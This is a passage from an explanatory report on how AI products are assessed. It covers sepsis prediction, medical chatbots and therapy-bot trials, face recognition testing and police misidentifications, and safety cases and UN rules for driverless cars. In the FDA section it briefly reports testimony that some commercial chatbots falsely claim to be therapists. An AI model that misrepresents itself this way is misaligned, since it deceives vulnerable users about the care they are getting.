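Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as it tells customers to do. The objection is partly valid, since a different threshold would have changed the numbers of alerts and misses, but it would not have changed the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. In 2022 Epic released a revised version that relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and it advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. In guidance that year, the FDA said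 it regards this kind of software as a medical device, and in 2024 it authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis.

A second Michigan study, from 2024, suggests how a developer could honestly arrive at a much better figure. The Epic model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the study counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model was partly detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. All three figures are correct, but only the last two are of much use for judging whether the tool gives an early warning. An assessment standard for sepsis tools would have to specify the point after which predictions no longer count.

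### BS 30440

The British Standards Institution came closer than most organisations to writing an assessment standard for medical AI when it published BS 30440, a validation framework, in 2023. The framework covers products that help diagnose, treat or manage health conditions, from image-reading software to chatbots for patients, and its requirements are written so that an auditor can check them.

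The standard covers a product's inception, development, validation, deployment and monitoring, and requires evidence at each stage. A supplier of a sepsis tool would first have to document the clinical need and the expected benefit. It would then have to show that its data suit the tool's intended patients, that the tool performs well enough, that staff can safely fit it into their work, and that it doesn't serve some groups of patients much worse than others. Finally, it would need a plan for monitoring performance after launch. An auditor working through this list would at least have asked how well Epic's tool performs on another hospital's patients and what nurses do when it raises an alert.

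But like other broad standards, the framework does not set numerical thresholds, such as the minimum sensitivity for a sepsis tool. The supplier sets its own thresholds and justifies them, and two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether the justification is adequate.

Use of BS 30440 also seems limited, and there is little public sign of certified products. British device law doesn't require the standard. Its drafters hoped hospitals would demand certification when buying AI, but National Health Service buyers generally rely on a different checklist, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria.

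American hospitals, universities and technology companies have tried something similar through the Coalition for Health AI. Its *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI Implementation Guidance and Assurance for Healthcare* (2023) mentions a review of 415 published models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from medical images, none of which met its intended purpose. The coalition wants developers to measure a tool's benefit by its effect on the intended outcomes, compared with the hospital's previous practice, and to decide in advance how they will respond if monitoring finds a problem. These demands are sensible, but the blueprint mostly describes what a future standards guide should contain.

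### How a chatbot stays outside device law

Whether software counts as a medical device in the United States depends largely on what its maker says it is for. Since 2016 the law has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. An app advertised as a treatment for depression is therefore a device and needs evidence, while another company's app with the same language model and nearly the same conversations may not need any if it is offered for "emotional wellness".

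Tobey and colleagues think some companies are probably avoiding the FDA in this way. They also note that in 2022 the agency chose not to enforce its rules for some low-risk mental-health software that might legally be a device, such as symptom trackers and reminders. The agency has since loosened its wellness exemption, according to MedTech Dive, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT remain outside its remit. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee in November 2025 that nearly a quarter of language-model users in one study had used them for mental health. He also said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

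By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, though it had given at least two generative mental-health products a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review. A pilot programme called TEMPO lets some companies collect data from real patients without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice. Most other companies are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", as the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive, and keep to tasks such as administration until the agency explains what evidence it wants.

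The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, invited comments until October and is explicitly not guidance. It places each product on a grid, with one axis running from software that only informs people to software that acts by itself, and the other reflecting how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Since nobody can test every possible conversation, the paper also suggests a "competency-based assessment", loosely modelled on how doctors qualify through exams and supervised practice. This would combine benchmarks with some clinical confirmation, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

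The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, even if another company supplied the underlying model. But Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, and that formal policy could be months or years away. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

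### Exam scores and stress tests

If benchmarks are going to be half of the assessment, what they predict matters a great deal. The most widely used medical benchmark, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams. Language models passed it years ago and now get nearly perfect scores on such exams.

A licensing exam is a reasonable test for a medical student because other parts of the training cover what it leaves out, such as examining a patient or noticing that someone is embarrassed to mention a symptom. A model may be assessed by the exam alone. The review of 445 benchmarks found this problem of construct validity throughout the field.

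Models can also reach correct answers by unsound methods. Tobey and colleagues describe a Microsoft Research study from September 2025 that stress-tested six leading models on medical questions involving images. The models often still answered correctly after the researchers removed the image. They also changed their answers when the prompt was trivially altered, and gave convincing but faulty reasoning. A correct answer without the scan can be a legitimate inference, since a patient's age and symptoms can make one diagnosis much more likely. But the score would have misled a hospital that bought such a model to read scans. The six models are no longer current, so the finding is better evidence about the benchmarks than about what a hospital could buy today.

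Newer benchmarks try to get closer to practice. *MentalHospital* (2026) has models and human clinicians interview virtual psychiatric patients. On its objective measures, medical trainees beat the best specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points, and experienced clinicians beat it by 37. But assessors rated the best models as highly as the experts, or higher, on expressed empathy, diagnostic rigour and the appropriateness of treatment. An exam score would not have shown both results. However, a trial with real people exposed a problem with using virtual patients.

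### The Oxford-led trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

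The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different language model. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one when talking with a user | Chose the right level of care when tested alone |
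|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In all three chatbot groups, fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

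Information was lost in both directions between users and chatbots. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details that a doctor would have asked for. The chatbots suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were poor at picking the right one. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

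Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They picked 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions and found that a model could score above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and for each chatbot, the scenarios that were hard for them were unrelated to those that were hard for people. This casts doubt on using any benchmark that relies on virtual patients, including *MentalHospital*, to predict how the public will fare.

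The trial has clear limits. The participants weren't ill, and Ethan Goh of Stanford University said in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that people may talk differently about their own health than about made-up scenarios. The models date from 2024 and are several generations behind today's. The researchers reply in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. They may be right, but a chatbot that asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation could well do much better, and the 2024 percentages shouldn't be used to describe it. The result about testing still applies. The models in the trial could already identify nearly all the relevant conditions, so a higher exam score couldn't have fixed the problem, and neither of the cheap tests detected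 it.

### A therapy chatbot against a waiting list

Therapy chatbots are harder to assess because the conversation is itself the treatment. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes the usefulness and safety of general-purpose models in this field as still uncertain. In March 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot in *NEJM AI*. Their chatbot, Therabot, was purpose-built and trained on dialogues the team wrote.

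The trial enrolled 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them access to Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with the chatbot, and the differences remained at eight weeks.

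A difference of 3.5 points is large enough for patients to notice. But people on a waiting list know they aren't being treated, and may not start to feel better until their turn comes. The trial can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from the effect of having something attentive to talk to every day, and it doesn't show how the chatbot compares with a human therapist, a self-help book or ChatGPT. A comparison with whatever people would otherwise have used, like the one in the Oxford-led trial, would have been a harder test.

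Staff also supervised the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as talk of suicide, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. The trial is therefore evidence for a chatbot supervised by clinicians, and its results may not apply to the same software sold without that supervision.

### Do trials cost more than they are worth?

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA's discussion paper drew hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, sets out the industry's case in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It wants products tested on the specific tasks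 they are meant to do, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, rather than for general "competency". It also asks the FDA to say when "shadow mode", in which the software runs alongside normal care without influencing it, would be enough.

Much of this is reasonable. The sepsis case shows why task-specific tests are needed, and the Chamber is right that regulators should count the harm from needless hospital visits as well as from missed emergencies. Delay also harms people, although nobody can identify them. The Oxford-led trial supports the complaint about speed, since its researchers finished collecting data in October 2024 but didn't publish until February 2026, by which time developers had replaced the models. However, shadow mode couldn't have revealed what that trial found, because nobody acts on the software's advice in shadow mode.

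The 2025 JAMA Summit report says the health effects of medical AI tools "are often not quantified because evaluations are extremely challenging or not required". FDA clearance doesn't necessarily require proof of better outcomes. The report proposes making evaluation faster and cheaper through new methods, shared data and incentives for hospitals to take part, so that patients don't have to choose between waiting years and using untested products.

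Recent trials suggest this is feasible. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which 16 clinics in Kenya enrolled 9,691 patients in just 12 weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so there may have been no benefit. The researchers judged the tool safe. *SymptomAI* (2026) used Fitbit's app to randomise 13,917 people among five versions of a symptom-checking chatbot. This is a quick way to find the best version, but it can't show whether using a chatbot left people better off, because every group had one.

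The Kenyan trial also shows where the developers have a point. Failures were rare, so even a useful tool would have had trouble proving itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1.5%, a simple trial needs about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.02\times 0.98+0.015\times 0.985)}{(0.02-0.015)^2}\approx 10{,}800$$

patients in each group, and more when it randomises clinicians instead of patients. A start-up can't do that for every release.

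Regulators could let some products onto the market with less evidence and require the maker to collect the rest. The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the focus on monitoring but told MedTech Dive that current standards for it are looser than they should be. Hospitals used the sepsis model for years before outsiders published how many cases it missed. Lee and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement, in which a clearance expires unless the company produces confirmatory data. This would give companies a reason to look for problems, which they now mostly lack because finding one could lose them their market.

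## Face recognition, where a standard test exists

Face recognition software has had an agreed test method for much longer than most AI products. The main standard, ISO/IEC 19795-1, was first published in 2006, and NIST publishes comparable results for hundreds of algorithms. But no standard sets an acceptable error rate, and police forces that use the software have largely had to decide that for themselves.

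Face recognition software extracts measurements from two photographs of faces and calculates a score for how similar they are. If the score is above a threshold, the software reports a match. The **false match rate** is the share of comparisons between photographs of different people that produce a match. The **false non-match rate** is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that don't produce a match.

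Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones. For example, an airport gate with a threshold of 0.8 might turn away one genuine traveller in 100 and admit one impostor in 10,000. At 0.9, it might turn away eight genuine travellers in 100 and admit one impostor in a million. A vendor can report a very low rate for either error by accepting more of the other, so a buyer needs to see both rates at the same threshold.

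### What ISO/IEC 19795 fixes

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* (2021), which applies to fingerprints, irises and voices as well as faces, distinguishes three types of test. A technology evaluation runs algorithms on stored samples, so other testers can repeat it exactly. In a scenario evaluation, volunteers use a complete system in an imitation of the real setting. An operational evaluation measures the system in actual use. This is the most realistic test, but it is hard to repeat, and the testers may not know everyone's true identity.

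Many of the rules prevent testers from making a product look better than it is, even by accident. Testers may not use people whose images were used to develop or tune the product. They must decide in advance which samples to exclude, and leave a realistic interval between the two photographs of each person, because faces age. The number of people matters more than the number of comparisons, since software that makes an error on one person will probably make errors on that person again.

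The report must give both error rates at the same thresholds, and describe the system, the participants, the test conditions and the size of the test. ISO/IEC discourages single-number summaries. Testers must also estimate the uncertainty of their results, but they don't have to report it, so a buyer could receive a compliant report without a margin of error.

A newer part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 10* (2024), sets requirements for estimating and reporting differences in performance between demographic groups. It covers failures to capture a usable image as well as recognition errors. Testers need to know the demographic make-up of the population the algorithm will be used on, but not how the algorithm works.

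ISO/IEC 19795 is therefore a test-method standard. Part 1 says testers can use it to check whether a system meets specified performance requirements, but someone else has to set those requirements. It also doesn't cover safety, human factors, privacy rules, the balance of costs and benefits, or people who deliberately try to fool the system.

### NIST's continuing tests

Developers can have NIST test their algorithms free of charge. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated 2025), the tests run continuously, and each developer may submit one algorithm to each of the main tests every four months. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports that most participants are commercial suppliers. They submit compiled software, which NIST runs without examining how it works.

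NIST holds the test photographs itself, and has since extended this approach to other AI models. A 2018 evaluation used more than 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people, according to NIST. The four-month wait between submissions slows attempts to tune an algorithm to the test by trial and error. NIST publishes error rates under each developer's name for several kinds of image, such as police mugshots and webcam photographs.

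There are separate tests for one-to-one comparison, as at a passport gate, and one-to-many search, which looks for a face in a database. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the one-to-one test covered more than 350 algorithms in March 2026. Algorithms from QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics were among the most accurate. Even Iris ID's, which ranked 112th on one set of border photographs, missed only 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million.

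The French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had achieved top performance in the latest one-to-many test results. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) had earlier reported that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, with false matches in 0.1% of searches for people who weren't in the database.

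A buyer can learn more from these tables than from almost any other public evidence about an AI product. However, the algorithms in the 2019 report were prototypes from developers' laboratories. A customer may get a different version, use a worse camera or choose another threshold.

### How many alerts are correct?

Searching a longer list gives the software more chances to make a false match. If the false match rate is $m$ and the software compares a face with $N$ others, the chance of at least one false match is roughly

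$$1-(1-m)^N$$

At a false match rate of one in a million, a list of 1,000 people produces a false match for about one passer-by in 1,000. With 100,000 people on the list, that rises to almost one in ten. ISO/IEC gives this approximation but warns that it can be inaccurate, partly because comparisons involving the same person are related.

According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live face recognition in March 2026. The software compares passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people and alerts officers near the camera to possible matches.

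Suppose 50,000 people pass such a camera, and ten of them are wanted. The software detects nine of the ten and triggers a false alert for one in every 1,000 other people. This gives nine true alerts and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of alerts are correct (9 out of 59), even though the software classifies about 99.9% of people correctly.

The result depends heavily on how many wanted people there are in the crowd. In general, if a share $w$ of passers-by are wanted, the software detects a share $d$ of them, and it falsely flags a share $f$ of everyone else, the proportion of correct alerts is

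$$\frac{wd}{wd+(1-w)f}$$

With the same software and the same threshold, this gives:

| Wanted people among 50,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 on average | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 50 | 64% |

A laboratory can measure $d$ and $f$, but estimating $w$ requires knowing where the camera will go. If a stricter threshold cut false alerts to one in 10,000 and the system detected eight of the ten wanted people, about 62% of alerts would be correct, but the system would miss one more suspect.

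Whether 15% is acceptable depends on what officers do after an alert. Fifty false alerts a day may be acceptable for finding nine dangerous people if an officer just glances at two photographs and lets the wrongly flagged person walk on, but clearly not if officers handcuff everyone the software flags. You can't tell whether the rate is acceptable from a test-method standard or from a product's place at the top of NIST's table.

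### A test of British police software

Police more often search for a suspect after the event, using an image from a security camera or a phone. British forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They use software from Cognitec, one of the vendors ID Tech had praised for their NIST results.

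The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes an independent test of this software, commissioned by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The laboratory (NPL) followed the standard ISO/IEC 19795. It used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 real custody images. The database contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others.

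With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But then it also returns a list of innocent people whenever the suspect isn't in the database. NPL therefore tested several thresholds:

| Threshold | Right person missed | False match, all searches | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
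| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The false-match columns cover searches for people who weren't in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, the false-match rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The figure for Black women is imprecise because it is based on only 60 volunteers. Its standard error is 2.6 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 5% to 15%, but even the low end is far above the rate for white women.

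At 0.9 the false matches disappeared, but the software missed 13% of Black people who were in the database, compared with 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are absent, statistically insignificant or inconsequential for the people affected. Statistical insignificance is a weak criterion, because a significant difference is less likely to be found in a smaller test. At a threshold of 0.85, for instance, false matches were too rare for NPL to find a significant difference, although the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people.

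The test was a technology evaluation, so it doesn't show how the software performs in real investigations. The volunteers' photographs were generally good, whereas police also search with dashcam and doorbell footage. The police database is about 100 times larger than NPL's, which would normally produce more false matches at the same threshold.

### Choosing the threshold

Police chiefs learned about the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained about losing investigative leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

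That is a large loss, but it doesn't show how many useful leads disappeared. On NPL's photographs, even a threshold of 0.9 kept 92% of the correct matches. If police images behaved similarly, most of the lost results were probably wrong. If police images score much lower than the test photographs, many of the lost results could have been correct, but then NPL's error rates are a poor guide to police searches. Checking a sample of the lost results against the outcomes of the investigations would have helped to show how many were correct.

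The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the two journalists which threshold was in use, but the Home Office said the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In NPL's table, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, hadn't known about the problem despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. It called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

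In effect, the police privately set their own acceptance criterion after seeing the results. ISO/IEC 19795 allowed NPL to measure the error rates at each threshold, but it gave nobody grounds to object to the threshold the police chose.

### Human review and wrongful arrests

In response to these error rates, the Home Office says that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must examine every possible match, and that police treat a match as intelligence and look for other evidence before acting on it. It argues that this reduces the risk of investigating the wrong person. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained.

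On 8 January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary committed 100 miles from where he had been at the time (Doughty Street Chambers, *Automated facial recognition software*). Facial recognition software had matched him to the suspect. Thames Valley Police said officers had also compared the images themselves (Liberty Investigates, *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*). But when Choudhury asked during his interview whether the suspect looked anything like him, the officers laughed at the lack of resemblance (Liberty Investigates, *The rise of facial recognition policing*). The force later acknowledged that bias in the software may have contributed to the arrest.

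Human review surely catches many errors, but it isn't an independent second test. The software picks the most similar faces from millions of photographs, so officers often have to tell apart people who look alike, and they already know the computer has suggested a match. The National Physical Laboratory left operators' decisions out of its evaluation, so its report contains no error rate for human review, the safeguard the Home Office relies on most.

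American police have made similar mistakes. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). These cases don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many mistakes never became public.

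The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm from IDEMIA, which it chose partly based on its own tests of the bidders' software. It says police can use the new algorithm at settings with no significant demographic variation. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the current system.

A US court has limited what police may do with a face recognition match. Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after such a match, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He alleges that the police department's own policy allowed face recognition only for leads. In November 2026, a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed and ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit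 Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Under that ruling, police need other evidence before an arrest, whatever the software's error rate.

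## Driverless cars and the safety case

Driverless cars have no agreed test for the whole job of driving, unlike face recognition, which has an agreed test but no agreed limit. Nobody can list every situation a car will meet, and a developer that only had to pass fifty fixed scenarios could tune its cars to those fifty. Standards bodies and regulators have turned instead to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions.

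### Faults, blind spots and the whole vehicle

A driverless taxi might hit a pedestrian because a wire to its brakes has come loose. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, deals with faults like this in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including software bugs. The maker works out which hazards a malfunction could cause and rates each one by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, and higher levels call for stricter design and checking. For hardware at level D, ISO 26262 suggests that random failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. It gives no such figure for software, because bugs don't appear at random the way worn components fail.

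A car can also kill someone while every part works as designed. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. American crash investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, from the limits of sensors and software or from foreseeable misuse. Engineers address known dangerous situations by improving the car or restricting where it drives. They also use simulations and road tests to search for unknown ones, until the remaining risk meets criteria that the company has set and justified.

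UL 4600 covers the safety case for an autonomous product as a whole. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, published it in April 2020, and the third edition added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). ISO 26262 already required a safety case, but only for faults. UL 4600 also covers testing, data, maintenance, the supply chain, and people around the car.

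Much of the document consists of prompts, which are lists of things the safety case has to consider, such as what happens when a sensor gets dirty. The developer chooses how to deal with each item and what evidence to offer. UL says the standard doesn't define pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk and doesn't cover road testing. "We're not standardizing the product," said Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting, in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

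Engineers often overlook a hazard altogether, and a long list of prompts written by people who have seen other projects fail is a good defence against that. But the lists are not exhaustive, and UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. A company could address every prompt and still accept too much risk.

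### Claim, argument, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a claim about the product. The argument explains why the claim should hold, usually by dividing it into smaller claims, and evidence supports each of those. The assumptions are whatever the company takes for granted. An invented case for a driverless taxi that has to deal with freeway roadworks could look like this:

| Part | Example |
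|---|---|
| Claim | The taxi enters a closed lane in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with roadworks |
| Argument | It recognises closures from cones, signs and map updates, and moves to an open lane in time. If it can't tell which lanes are open, it stops somewhere safe and contacts remote staff |
| Evidence | Simulated closures, track tests with real cones, and records of freeway drives with a safety driver |
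| Assumptions | Road crews use standard cones and signs, and remote staff answer within seconds |

A reviewer can challenge any row. The simulated cones may look too clean, or the safety driver may have taken over before anyone could see what the car would do. The assumptions deserve the most suspicion. If police close a road by driving slowly across all its lanes, without using cones, thousands of successful tests with cones are little evidence of how the car will behave. A good safety case therefore also explains how the company will find out that an assumption has failed. The reviewer can question the figure of one in 1,000 too, but UL 4600 doesn't contain a better one.

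Safety cases are much older than driverless cars. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Developers of general-purpose AI models have now started to borrow the idea.

Safety cases have also failed badly. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a recently completed safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that its writers had left about 40% of the hazards open, and that the people involved generally assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The review didn't recommend abandoning safety cases, but its findings show how easily one can become paperwork for a conclusion everybody already believes.

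### The United Nations regulation

*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules cover vehicles that can do all the driving in defined conditions, including vehicles that need a person ready to take over.

UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale, such as the European Union and Japan. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries including the United States, Canada and China, which can choose whether to write it into national law.

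Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July. The regulation is adopted and takes effect six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of them object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

A company seeking approval will need several kinds of evidence:

- **Audit:** It must run a safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, and auditors check it.
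- **Safety case:** It must argue that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".
- **Tests:** It must support the argument with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. UN News (2026) adds that simulators and other test environments must themselves meet credibility criteria.
- **Monitoring:** It must report critical events promptly once the cars are on the road, and submit safety data every year.

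The authority reviews the safety case and audits whether the company's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog. The rules also assume that a car's software won't keep learning as it drives. Such learning would undermine the evidence gathered before approval. This arrangement is much stronger than the EU's for hiring software, which the provider can usually assess itself.

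However, the pass mark is the performance of a "competent and careful driver", which can be interpreted in different ways. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determine what such a driver would do, and no single approach is presumed better. The choice of approach could matter in practice. At 50 km/h, a driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 28 metres, while one who takes a second and a half to react needs about 35. Either could plausibly count as competent, but an automated car that stops in 31 metres would outperform only the slower one.

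The Japanese co-chair of the group told the forum in March 2026 that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This was a deliberate choice and a reasonable one, since a fixed set of tests would cover only a small part of what happens on roads. But approval authorities will have to make many judgements that a car-seat laboratory does not, and different authorities may reach different conclusions.

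GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a British paper from September that found requirements in Regulation 185 with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. A fuller guidance document went to the forum's November session. In October the Netherlands proposed an AI management system for vehicles, partly modelled on ISO/IEC 42001, which would avoid product-specific AI tests and new approvals for model updates. This would save developers a lot of work, but it would replace some of the evidence about the car with evidence about how the company manages its AI.

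### The American position

In May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule in force specifically for automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked for public comments on the proposed UN regulation in January, in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). It is also replacing its voluntary guidance from 2017, one chapter at a time. Possible chapters include safety cases and work zones, but comments are open until July 2027. Meanwhile, NHTSA relies heavily on its power to seek recalls and on crash reports, which it has required from operators of automated vehicles since 2021.

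In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars without a driver and another to deploy them to the public. The DMV can restrict a permit if it considers the cars dangerous, as it did with Waymo's in November 2026.

### How many miles without a death?

A company could try to skip the argument and let its record speak. Say it wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars cause deaths less often than some rate $p$ per mile. The earlier calculation about chatbot prompts works for miles too, provided that deaths occur independently. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is about $e^{-pn}$, and setting it to 5% gives

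$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Under the zero-failure rule, a company tests the safety of its driverless cars by having them drive a set distance without a death. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. "Driving to Safety", a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculates that the cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

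One death makes the task a good deal harder, even if the cars are in fact safer than people:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 |
| 1 | 435 |
| 2 | 578 |
| 3 | 711 |

These distances only establish that the cars are no worse than average. To show that they cause less than half the average number of deaths per mile, the company would need twice as many miles. Strictly speaking, the miles are evidence only about the software version that drove them, on those roads. A developer that releases a new version every few weeks will never accumulate 275 million miles on any one version before launch.

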